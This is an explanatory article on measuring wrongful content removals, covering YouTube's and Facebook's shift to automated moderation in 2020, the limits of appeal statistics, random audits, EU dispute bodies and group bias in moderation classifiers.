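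It is also hard to say how much the policy that caused these extra mistakes helped YouTube's users. YouTube measures misses by having people review a sample of watched videos to estimate the share of views that go to violating ones. In the last two weeks of March and the first two of April, it had too few people to review the whole sample. Removing more videos should have reduced the misses, which was the policy's purpose, but the removal counts don't show by how much.

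### Facebook and Instagram removed less where they needed people

Facebook's own figures are more mixed than press reports that YouTube had removed too much and Facebook too little. The table draws on Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), a data sheet covering both of its platforms.

| Platform and category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
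| Facebook: terrorism | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Facebook: violent and graphic posts | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Facebook: suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: hate speech | 808,900 | 3.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and exploitation | 1 million | 479,400 |
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |

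These are posts that Facebook "took action on", which usually means removing them but can also mean covering them with a warning.

The growth in hate speech removals is weak evidence about the effect of losing reviewers. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributes it to better detection in English and to automation that Facebook had extended to more posts in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Rosen ran Facebook's safety work and had an incentive to present the increase as progress, but wider language coverage would have produced more removals in any year, and some of the expansion came before the reviewers left.

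Removals of suicide and self-injury posts fell even though Facebook had tried to protect that work. Zuckerberg said in March that he was "surging" the number of people on it because he feared that isolation would harm people's mental health. He also expected less disruption where Facebook's software found a high share of the removed posts before any user reported them. That share, which Facebook publishes, was about 98% for suicide and self-injury on Facebook, but removals there still fell by nearly half. On Instagram they fell by 79%.

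The prediction failed because finding a post is different from deciding what to do with it. Rosen wrote that Facebook relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation. They also help improve the tools that find identical or nearly identical copies, so when they review fewer new posts, the tools are likely to catch fewer copies. He told reporters that it is very hard for reviewers to look at such material at home "with people around them", according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook removed 7 million posts in Q2 for false coronavirus information* (2020).

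Without reviewers, YouTube mostly let its software remove suspected violations, which leads to wrongful removals. Facebook seems to have left up many suspicious posts in these categories, which leads to missed violations. In AI agent terms, YouTube failed closed and Facebook failed open, though neither did so everywhere.

The falls in removals are uncertain evidence of the effect of staffing, because removal counts also change for unrelated reasons. On a later press call about its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), Facebook attributed a drop in child exploitation removals at the end of 2020 to a technical fault and to the fading of posts that had gone viral the quarter before. Removals of suicide posts on Facebook itself were already unstable, at 2.5 million and 5 million in the last two quarters of 2019, so the drop from 1.7 million to 911,000 is not remarkable on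 its own.

The Instagram figures are more convincing. Removals of suicide and self-injury content there ranged from about 846,000 to 1.3 million a quarter for three quarters, then fell to 275,000. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that they returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter of 2020, when Facebook had more reviewers. Instagram's removals for child nudity and exploitation also recovered, to 1 million. Better software may have helped, but removals fell when the reviewers left and recovered as they returned, as one would expect if the work depended on them.

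Facebook also removed 7 million posts in the second quarter for false claims about the coronavirus. The data sheet has no category for misinformation, so the new rules probably did not inflate the figures in the table. The rules may have lowered some figures, because Facebook had made harmful COVID-19 posts one of the priorities for its remaining reviewers.

### What happened when Facebook cut back appeals

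Facebook normally offers a second review to anyone whose post it removes. From March 2020, it warned people that it probably would not look at the post again. They could still say that they disagreed with the removal, and Facebook used this feedback to improve its accuracy. Rosen later wrote that Facebook had reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts.

The data sheet shows no appeals on Instagram in the second quarter. The digital rights group EFF compared the number of posts restored in the first and second quarters. In the child nudity and exploitation category, Instagram restored 16,200 items after appeals in the first quarter, about 1.6% of what it had removed. In the second quarter it restored 10.

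If Instagram had restored 1.6% of the second-quarter removals too, about 7,800 items would have come back. EFF concludes that much wrongly removed material stayed down. That is very likely right, although the true number could be well above or below 7,800. Facebook says it concentrated on the most harmful material in this category, which may have reduced mistakes. But the 16,200 figure includes only people who appealed successfully, so it may leave out other mistakes.

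Anyone reading the second-quarter figures alone would have thought the system almost perfect, with 10 corrections to 479,400 removals.

By EFF's reading of the data sheet, Facebook restored 199,200 posts in its terrorism category in the first quarter and 533,000 in the second. The second-quarter figure is about 6% of the 8.7 million it removed that quarter, more than four times YouTube's overall rate for the same months. EFF attributes the contrast with Instagram to Facebook users' ability to appeal, but it also reports that none of the 533,000 restorations followed an appeal. Facebook must have found those mistakes some other way, possibly through its own checks or through the complaints it chose to review.

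The number of hate speech posts that Facebook restored without an appeal rose from 59,100 to 145,800, according to ADL's *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure Scope and Impact of Hate Speech*. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, called for an explanation of the increase. Removals more than doubled over the same period, so the share of removed posts restored this way stayed at about 0.6%. In the third quarter, that share rose to about 1%, with 232,400 posts restored. Mistakes may have become more common, or Facebook may have had more people free to look for them.

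Some press accounts of these figures are wrong. Scott and Kayali report that successful appeals on Facebook fell from 2.3 million to 12,600. Both numbers appear to include all appeals over adult nudity, successful or not. If so, users appealed about 6% of nudity removals in the first quarter and 0.04% in the second, which shows how far Facebook had closed the appeals process. The same article says that removals for child exploitation fell by at least 40%, which is true of Instagram, but they rose on Facebook.

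### Penalties, extra appeal staff and the return of reviewers

To limit the harm to uploaders during the period of heavier automation, YouTube did not issue Community Guidelines strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. A strike normally stops a channel from posting for a week, and YouTube closes a channel that receives three within 90 days. Uploaders who lost a permitted video usually avoided these penalties.

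YouTube closed about 2 million channels in each quarter, even though video removals nearly doubled. This is consistent with the policy on strikes but is little evidence of how well the policy worked, because more than 90% of the closures in the second quarter were for spam, scams or misleading content.

YouTube also expected more appeals and put extra staff on them. A senior reviewer who did not make the original decision normally judges each one. In effect, YouTube moved some of its limited reviewer time from before removal to after it. This saves a great deal of labour, because people examine 325,000 contested videos instead of millions of flagged ones. But it leaves permitted videos offline while their owners wait, and it doesn't help uploaders who never appeal.

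Facebook saved more labour by dropping most appeals, but it lost a source of information about its own errors. Scott and Kayali report that dozens of Syrian activists who documented the war lost their accounts overnight, often with no right to appeal.

In September 2020, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was using more human reviewers again (Barker and Murphy, *YouTube reverts to human moderators in fight against misinformation*, 2020). He said that the software was good at identifying videos that might be harmful but often not so good at deciding which to remove, and that people made more nuanced decisions, particularly on hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Tubefilter asked how many reviewers had left and how many had returned, but had no answer when it published *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After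 Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020).

Facebook's return was slower. In November most of its reviewers were still working from home, where they did not handle the worst material, according to Manila Bulletin's *Facebook reports progress on curbing hateful abusive content* (2020). About 200 contract moderators had just signed a petition for safer conditions as the company called people back to its offices.

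Mohan defended the summer's removals by saying that hardly anyone had seen the videos. He said more than 50% had no views when YouTube took them down, and more than 80% had fewer than ten. YouTube's published figures are a little less favourable. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% had no views and 24%, or about 2.7 million videos, had more than ten.

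The 42% of removed videos with no views was low by YouTube's standards. In every quarter of 2018 and 2019, between 65% and 81% of the removed videos first flagged by software had no views. The 2020 figure covers all removed videos, but software flagged 95% of those, so the difference in definition cannot account for the gap. A larger share of removed videos had therefore been viewed in the quarter when YouTube relied most on software. YouTube may have been removing older videos as it broadened its removals, but the published figures don't show whether it was.

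Low view counts are a good defence of the correct removals, because they mean that the software stopped harmful videos before they spread. They do not justify the wrongful removals, because a permitted video removed before anyone watched it has lost its entire audience, and its view count does not measure how many people would have watched it.

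## What do appeals reveal about wrongful removals, and what do they miss?

Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals but reveal little about the total. In a recent quarter, the number of videos YouTube reinstated was less than 1% of the number it removed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, re-judged random samples of its removals in 2025 and found that about one in ten was a mistake. YouTube is not necessarily more accurate, because its figure counts only mistakes that someone contested successfully, while Meta's also includes mistakes that nobody contested.

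In this section, a removal is wrongful if the post broke none of the platform's own rules. In the passages on copyright, a removal is wrongful if the post did not break the law.

### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

In late 2019, 22% of appeals to YouTube succeeded. Matt Koval, YouTube's liaison to video creators, said a very high rate would suggest that YouTube made a lot of errors, according to Tubefilter (2020). He added that Facebook and Reddit had rates similar to YouTube's. But the success rate also depends on who appeals.

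A hypothetical platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them by mistake. A fifth of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The share of appeals that succeed then depends on how many people appeal correct removals.

| | 1% of correct removals appealed | 10% of correct removals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
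| Appeals against correct removals | 900 | 9,000 |
| Success rate of appeals | 69% | 18% |
| Wrongful removals, if that rate held for every removal | 69,000 | 18,000 |
| Actual wrongful removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If *e* is the share of removals that are wrongful, and *w* and *c* are the shares of wrongful and correct removals that people appeal, then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{we}{we + c(1-e)}$$

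The success rate equals the error rate *e* only when *w* and *c* are the same, and we have little reason to expect that. People who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, which raises the success rate above the error rate. But someone about to lose an account may appeal even a correct removal, which lowers the success rate.

YouTube's figures show how the success rate of appeals can change while the share of removals reversed barely moves. YouTube's *Appeals* page, as it stood in March 2025, listed 9,456,987 videos removed in a quarter, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. Uploaders therefore appealed about 5.1% of removals and won 15% of the time. In the first quarter of 2020, they had appealed 2.7% and won 25%. Reinstatements came to about 0.8% of removals, compared with 0.7% in 2020, so the lower success rate doesn't establish that YouTube had become more accurate. The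 rate may have fallen because more uploaders with weak cases were appealing or because reviewers had become stricter.

### What a count of reversals can prove

Three researchers at Meta argue that the number of successful appeals is useful even though the people who appeal are unrepresentative. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reason that each reversal of a real mistake is one wrongful removal, so the total cannot be lower than the number of such reversals. If *R* is the number of reversals and *ε* the share of them that did not correct a real mistake, then

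$$\text{wrongful removals} \geq (1-\varepsilon)R$$

When people stay silent, this minimum falls further below the true number, but it never rises above it.

One theoretical paper gives the example of a platform that makes a million removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has promised that no more than 3% will be wrong. The promise allows 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform has broken it unless more than 36% of the reversals restored content that was rightly removed. The paper doesn't test the argument on any platform's data. A low number of reversals also wouldn't show that a platform had kept its promise, because it may have heard few appeals rather than made few mistakes.

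On YouTube, the true share of wrongful removals could be far above the minimum. The 72,301 reinstatements amount to about 0.8% of removals. Failed appeals account for another 4.3%, and nobody appealed the remaining 95%. Even if every failed appeal concerned a video that deserved removal, the appeal figures alone would allow a wrongful share anywhere from 0.8% to 96%. Applying the 15% appeal success rate to every removal would give 1.4 million wrongful removals, but that assumes unappealed removals were wrongful as often as appealed ones.

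Reversals on appeal give a minimum rate of wrongful removal only if the reversals are correct. A platform may restore a correctly removed post out of goodwill, because the user supplied new information, or because the rule changed. Agarwal and colleagues exclude all these cases. They also require the reversals to come from the same group of removals. YouTube counts a reinstatement in the quarter when it happens, even if the removal came earlier, so its 0.8% is approximate.

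The number of reversals also depends on who judges the appeals. Content ID claimants review disputes over their own claims and have a financial reason to reject them. The senior reviewers who hear appeals against YouTube's other removals still apply the company's reading of its rules. A second AI system trained on the same examples as the first would probably uphold many of the same mistakes. Each wrongly rejected appeal lowers the count of reversals, and closing the appeals process can lower it almost to zero, as happened on Instagram in the spring of 2020.

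### Why people stay silent

YouTube has pointed to the low rate of Content ID disputes as a sign that errors are rare. EFF interviewed three established YouTubers for a white paper on Content ID and found another explanation: creators are afraid to dispute claims. A dispute can lead to a copyright strike, and a creator who gets three strikes within 90 days loses the channel, every video on it and the right to open another channel. YouTube repeatedly reminds creators of this risk, and many re-edit lawful videos until the claim disappears.

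In a later commentary, EFF describes a music reviewer who accepts every claim to avoid months of argument, and loses most or all of the direct income from the videos. Chris Person, who had to rebuild his channel of video game clips after losing his job, said he would do anything to avoid rebuilding it again. Other creators had urged colleagues to dispute claims on material they had the right to use, but found them too frightened to try.

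EFF campaigns against copyright filters, and most of the people it quotes make their living on YouTube, so they have more to lose than most users. Hobbyists may worry less about a strike, but they may also care less about winning an appeal. The interviews are good evidence that fear stops some people with valid cases from appealing, but they cannot show how many.

In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) studied another reason people don't complain, which is that they expect it not to work. They had 148 students at Tilburg University play a game in pairs. One player acted as a platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" meant taking a post down and "no" meant leaving it up, and each answer was right for half the mazes. The other player acted as the person who had posted, lost money with every takedown, and could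 pay to complain.

The payoffs imitated those of a platform that faces fines for illegal posts. The platform player risked losing earnings by wrongly leaving a post up, but a wrongful takedown cost that player nothing unless a complaint got through. Each complaint had a one-in-four chance of getting through, and if it did, the platform player decided whether to reverse the takedown.

As the platform players gained experience, their error rate rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, and the share of errors that were wrongful takedowns rose from 59% to 72%. The share of takedowns that posters complained about fell from 20% in the early rounds to 12% in the later ones.

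The last 15 rounds included about 350 takedowns, of which roughly 160, or nearly half, were wrongful. The posters made 44 complaints, nearly all about takedowns. Seven got through, and one led to a changed decision. Someone who counted only reversals would have found at most one of the wrongful takedowns.

Posters also complained about 27% of wrongful takedowns when the maze was easy but only 14% when it was hard. If people on real platforms behave similarly, successful appeals will overrepresent obvious mistakes relative to doubtful cases.

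In another version of the game, posters whose complaints had failed could pay to take the case to an outside body. If they won, they got back more than the fee, and the platform player had to accept the ruling. The share of takedowns that drew complaints rose to 44%, and the share of cases that ended correctly rose from 58% to 75%. Most of the improvement came from the outside body's rulings, since the platform players' first decisions were not significantly more accurate overall.

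Fiala and Husovec programmed the outside body never to make a mistake, which makes the final result look better than it would with a fallible one. Their game also had students solve mazes, so it doesn't measure how often people complain on real platforms. But the large rise in complaints is good evidence that people can stay silent because the process seems hopeless rather than because they agree with the decision. Fiala and Husovec suggest other reasons for silence that their game did not test. A post may not be worth the effort, its author may assume that the platform knows the law better, or the author may fear retaliation, such as the platform quietly showing later posts to fewer people.

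### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms treat their users, gives people the right to challenge moderation decisions both with the platform and before a certified independent body. These bodies are similar to the outside body in the experiment, but unlike that body, they cannot issue rulings that bind the platforms.

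The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that by February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). The appealed decisions include removals, actions on accounts and reductions in a post's reach. If most of the reversals corrected real mistakes, platforms made tens of millions of errors in two years. The 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because it covers only those that users appealed.

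The law also requires platforms to publish detailed data on their moderation, but the quality is uneven. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight large platforms' first reports in a new standard format, along with 630 million individual records from the second half of 2025. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. Agarwal and colleagues add that the law requires platforms to report accuracy without defining it. A platform that calculated its accuracy from complaints would appear more accurate whenever fewer people complained.

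The independent bodies overturn a larger share of the decisions they see. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one such body, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made more than 10,200 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 |
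| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of cases including defaults, and 59% excluding them. The 59% figure is a better guide to the quality of the platforms' decisions because nobody had examined the content in the default cases.

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 cases it reviewed where a platform had removed a post. It also disagreed in 63% of the more than 2,100 cases where users wanted a post removed and the platform had left it up. In both kinds of dispute, people bring cases that they think they can win, so the first figure doesn't show that half of all removals were wrongful. The same inference from the second figure would mean that nearly two-thirds of everything left on the platforms broke their rules, which is absurd.

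*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports an even higher rate at User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. User Rights rejected the platform's assessment in 72% of the cases where it reviewed the substance. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have an interest in showing that it is needed. The gap between the two bodies' rates may reflect different disputes or different judges.

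A user who wins a case before one of these bodies may still not get the post back. Eder and colleagues found that TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' conclusions in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. A platform's count of reinstatements can therefore omit wrongful removals that an independent body has identified.

### Re-judging a random sample

A random sample of removals doesn't depend on who appeals. It includes posts whose owners didn't appeal because they were afraid, had given up or never noticed the removal. If a platform draws 1,000 removals at random and reviewers find that 100 of the posts broke no rule, about 10% of all its removals were wrongful, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

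According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label sampled posts as violating or not, and Meta uses these labels to estimate precision, with a 95% range for sampling error. Sometimes two people judge the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides.

Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, which it calls false positive volume. It cannot simply apply its overall precision to every policy, because it acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter on Facebook but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company measures precision separately for each kind of violation and adds up the resulting errors. If *V* is the number of removals for a violation and *p* the precision, then

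$$\text{false positive volume} = \sum_i V_i(1-p_i)$$

An overall figure can hide a bad result in a small category. If a platform removed 350 million spam posts with 91% precision and 10 million violent posts with 60% precision, its overall precision would still be 90%.

Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It estimated about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than half a million a day across both, as reported by Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta says wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

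The latest levels are about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

If 10% of YouTube's removals were wrongful too, it would have wrongly removed about 946,000 videos in the quarter when it reinstated 72,301, and appeals would have corrected roughly one mistake in thirteen. YouTube has different rules and material, so its true rate could be well above or below 10%. YouTube samples watched videos to estimate the violations it fails to catch, but the data Google lists for YouTube's enforcement report don't include a similar check for wrongful removals, only appeals and reinstatements.

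Meta's figures cover most but not all of its enforcement actions. Labelling errors can also inflate the measured share of wrongful removals, because correct removals far outnumber wrongful ones. If 10% of removals were wrongful and reviewers mislabelled 5% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones, they would classify 14% of removals as wrongful. Meta says labelling mistakes typically do not affect its measurement, but its 95% range does not account for them.

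The reviewers also apply Meta's own interpretation of its rules. If the company misreads a rule both when it removes posts and when it audits them, the audit will count the mistakes as correct. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the same misreading would reduce successful appeals, so the two measures could agree and both be wrong. An outside body judging a random sample would be a better test than either Meta's audit or the disputes users choose to bring.

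A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

### What a filter cannot learn from its own rejections

Platforms also train their filters on past decisions, so gaps in the record of mistakes can lead to new mistakes. Statisticians use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where a decision determines whether anyone later finds out if it was right. For example, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court if released.

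When a filter leaves up a post that breaks the rules, thousands of people may see it and any of them can report it. When a filter wrongly removes a post, often only the person who posted it knows it is gone. If a filter were trained only on the posts it let through, its training data would include its misses but none of its wrongful removals, so the corrections would tend to make it stricter.

Adding appeals to the training data helps only with the mistakes that people contest. In the earlier example, users successfully appealed 2,000 of the 10,000 wrongful removals. If the platform treated every other removal as correct, the remaining 8,000 permitted posts would enter the training data as examples of violations. The next version of the filter would be more likely to remove similar posts. If people who write such posts had already learned that complaining was useless, the number of successful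 appeals might even fall as the filter got worse.

A platform that keeps removed posts can get the missing labels from a random audit, in which someone reads each sampled post and decides whether it broke a rule. An AI evaluator's rejections are sometimes harder to check. A person can read a rejected command and decide whether the agent had permission to run it, but may not be able to tell whether it would have done damage unless someone runs it, for instance in an isolated copy of the system.

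## Whose permitted posts are removed most often?

Tests suggest that moderation software misjudges some kinds of permitted posts more often than others, notably posts about LGBTQ, Black, Muslim and Jewish people and posts written in African American English or some varieties of Arabic. The size of the difference is uncertain because platforms rarely publish error rates for each group. Meta's random audits, for instance, give only an average for each platform.

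In this section, a removal is wrongful if the post broke none of the platform's own rules. Most of the tests cover classifiers that only score or flag text, so their errors would cause wrongful removals only if a platform acted on the scores or flags without review.

### How an average can hide a group

Suppose users write a million acceptable posts, 5% of them by members of a small group. A filter removes 8% of that group's acceptable posts and 1% of everyone else's.

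| | Everyone else | Small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 9,500 | 4,000 | 13,500 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 8% | 1.35% |

The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of acceptable posts:

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 8\% = 1.35\%$$

The average rate of wrongful removal is barely above what most users experience, yet one small group writes 5% of the acceptable posts and suffers 30% of the wrongful removals. A member of that group who writes a hundred acceptable posts can expect to lose eight, while anyone else can expect to lose one. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI evaluator whose false rejections were concentrated on one kind of task.

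A platform that cares only about its overall rate of wrongful removals has little reason to start with the small group. Halving that group's rate would lower the overall rate to 1.15%, while halving everyone else's would lower it to about 0.88%. A random audit would reveal the gap only if someone recorded which group each post came from, and the platform may not know this.

### Who reports losing posts

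In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, and oversampled racial minorities, LGBTQ people and conservatives.

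Among transgender respondents, 46% reported losing content, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents (those who are not transgender or non-binary). The figures were 34% for conservatives and 25% for moderates. Transgender people also reported losing accounts about twice as often as cisgender people, as did conservatives compared with moderates. Among Black respondents, 16% reported losing an account, compared with 10% of white respondents, but the difference in lost content was small enough to be due to chance.

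A second survey asked 207 people from these three groups what they had lost. The researchers compared each description with the platforms' rules, and the answers differed in kind:

- Fourteen of the 66 transgender participants had lost posts as "adult" content that seemed to follow the rules. One had posted a selfie with a taped chest, which Tumblr allowed. Ten had lost posts that criticised a dominant group, such as men or white people.
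- Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice.
- Fourteen of the 70 conservatives had lost what the researchers considered clear misinformation, and ten had lost adult content that did break the rules.

The researchers never saw the posts, so they relied on what people told them, and a person whose post broke a rule may describe it generously. The researchers also say that they are all politically liberal, which could have affected their judgment of what counted as misinformation or hate speech.

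The first survey also counted people rather than posts. A group could report more removals because its members post more, break more rules, attract more complaints from hostile users or object more often when their content is removed. Statistical controls for age, income and education don't address any of these explanations.

The study also does not isolate automated decisions. Participants attributed 68% of the content removals to the platform itself, which could mean software or staff, and about 23% to volunteer moderators. Many users can't tell who or what removed their posts. In *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (2023), Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 marginalised users about how they explained their removals, and note that such explanations can be wrong because users cannot see how the systems work.

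According to press reports cited by Haimson and colleagues, Facebook researchers examined a proposed automated system for Instagram in 2019 and found that it was 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Managers stopped the research and later introduced a similar system without testing it for racial bias. The finding concerns software alone, but a higher rate of disabled accounts does not necessarily mean a higher rate of accounts disabled by mistake.

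### More removals or more mistakes?

Some groups may lose more posts because they break the rules more often. Suppose two groups each write 100,000 posts, and a filter catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes 1% of permitted posts in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct removals | 900 | 2,700 |
| Wrongful removals | 990 | 970 |
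| All removals | 1,890 | 3,670 |

Group B has nearly twice as many posts removed, although its permitted posts face the same 1% risk of removal. A gap in removals alone therefore doesn't show that a filter is biased.

This probably explains much of what conservatives reported. Haimson and colleagues cite research on YouTube that found heavier moderation of comments under right-leaning videos and attributed it to more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship there. The explanation is less convincing for the transgender participants, because the removed content that most set them apart seemed to follow the rules.

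Researchers can try to adjust for rule-breaking, but if they measure it by the platform's own decisions, each wrongful removal counts as a violation and the bias disappears from the results.

Two kinds of study can distinguish wrongful removals from removals of posts that broke the rules. The first audits a random sample of each group's posts, including those the filter left up, to estimate a false positive rate for each group. This requires the platform's data and independent reviewers who understand the posts. The second changes only the group a sentence mentions or the apparent identity of its speaker, so any change in the verdict must come from that swap. Outsiders can run this test on any classifier they can query, but only with sentences that still make sense after the swap.

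### What tests of classifiers have found

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that human annotators of several widely used datasets had tended to rate tweets with features of African American English as more toxic. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data, compared their predictions for African American and Standard American English, and found racial bias with all five. Part of that gap could reflect what people were tweeting about, since the two sets of tweets differed in more than dialect.

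InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, ran a similar test at about the same time on Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. It compared the scores for tweets by 80 drag queens from the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* with those for tweets by several prominent white nationalists. The drag queens' average scores ranged from about 17% to 38%, and the white nationalists' from about 21% to 29%. Drag queens often insult each other affectionately, while white nationalists can express contempt in polite language. A website that hid comments above a fixed score could have hidden a larger share of some drag queens' tweets than of the white nationalists', although average scores don't measure how often such a website would make mistakes.

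Later audits tested moderation services that companies sell to other websites, using text that people had already labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran more than 570,000 items through five such services. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 19% of the acceptable items, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 20%, and an Anthropic model prompted to act as a moderator flagged 30%.

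They then divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate, so a ratio of 2 means the service wrongly flags text about that group twice as often as it does overall. On social media comments and similar short texts, OpenAI's highest ratio was 2.2, for text about non-Christian religions. But for Llama Guard and the Anthropic model, the highest ratios were for text about white people, at 2.3 and 2.0. Across the services, text that mentioned an identity was generally more likely to be wrongly flagged, with straight people and Christians the main exceptions. So the problem is partly that the services are sensitive to identity as a subject, which affects some majority groups too.

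Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five services during 2024 (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The table gives the services' false positive rates on three collections of text. ToxiGen is largely machine-written and avoids open abuse, Civil Comments contains longer comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with much more explicit language.

| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
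|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% |

Perspective's false positive rate is 35 times higher on HateXplain than on ToxiGen, so a false positive rate means little without a description of the text it was measured on. Perspective had a low false positive rate on ToxiGen, but it also missed 75% of the hateful statements there.

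The rates also varied by group. The services tended to flag too much text about Black and LGBTQ people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

These differences could arise because the harmless statements about some groups were harder to classify. To control for this, Hartmann and colleagues also compared each sentence about a marginalised group with the same sentence about its majority counterpart. Mentions of LGBTQ people raised the score with every service. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily push a harmless sentence over a threshold. The effect was small for Black people and women, and text about Latino people often scored lower than the same text about white people. The high error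 rates for text about Black people must therefore come largely from something other than the word "Black".

Newer language models do better on a simple test of this kind, at least on average. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current Chinese models on HateCheck, a public set of short English test sentences. All four scored above 95% when accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences counted equally. (HateCheck dates from 2021, so the models may have seen it in training.)

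One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. This is weak evidence of bias, because eight of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that differed only in the group mentioned, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, which comes from at most five sentences.

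The swap showed a clearer difference in missed hate speech. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. Its stated reason was often that the speaker merely disliked an individual. A model can therefore miss too much hate speech against a group without removing too many of that group's posts.

Nearly all these tests vary whom a sentence is about, not who wrote it. Gay people presumably write about being gay more than others do, so the two overlap, but a test of the word "gay" doesn't show whether a gay user's posts on other subjects are removed more often. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) varied the speaker instead, by adding a stated ethnicity or features of a dialect to the text. This changed some verdicts from all four language models, more often for some ethnicities than for others.

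Which moderation system a website uses also matters. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and ran them through seven systems. For the same hateful sentences about Christians, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 across systems. Most of the sentences were hateful, so the differences mainly concern what a system would miss. But a borderline post could also stay up on one website and be removed from another with similar rules.

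### Why the errors fall on some groups

People often attack minorities by name, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in a lot of abuse. In the HateXplain dataset, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity words that Hartmann and colleagues used were labeled hate speech. A classifier that flagged all of those sentences would be right 85% of the time, and training would reward it for doing so. On a platform where most people who write "gay" are talking about their lives, flagging every post that contains the word would be wrong most of the time.

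The companies don't disclose their training data, but their errors fit this explanation. Hartmann and colleagues examined 928 wrongly flagged texts to see which words had raised the score. The share of errors that were neutral sentences flagged because of an identity word ranged from 6% for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft.

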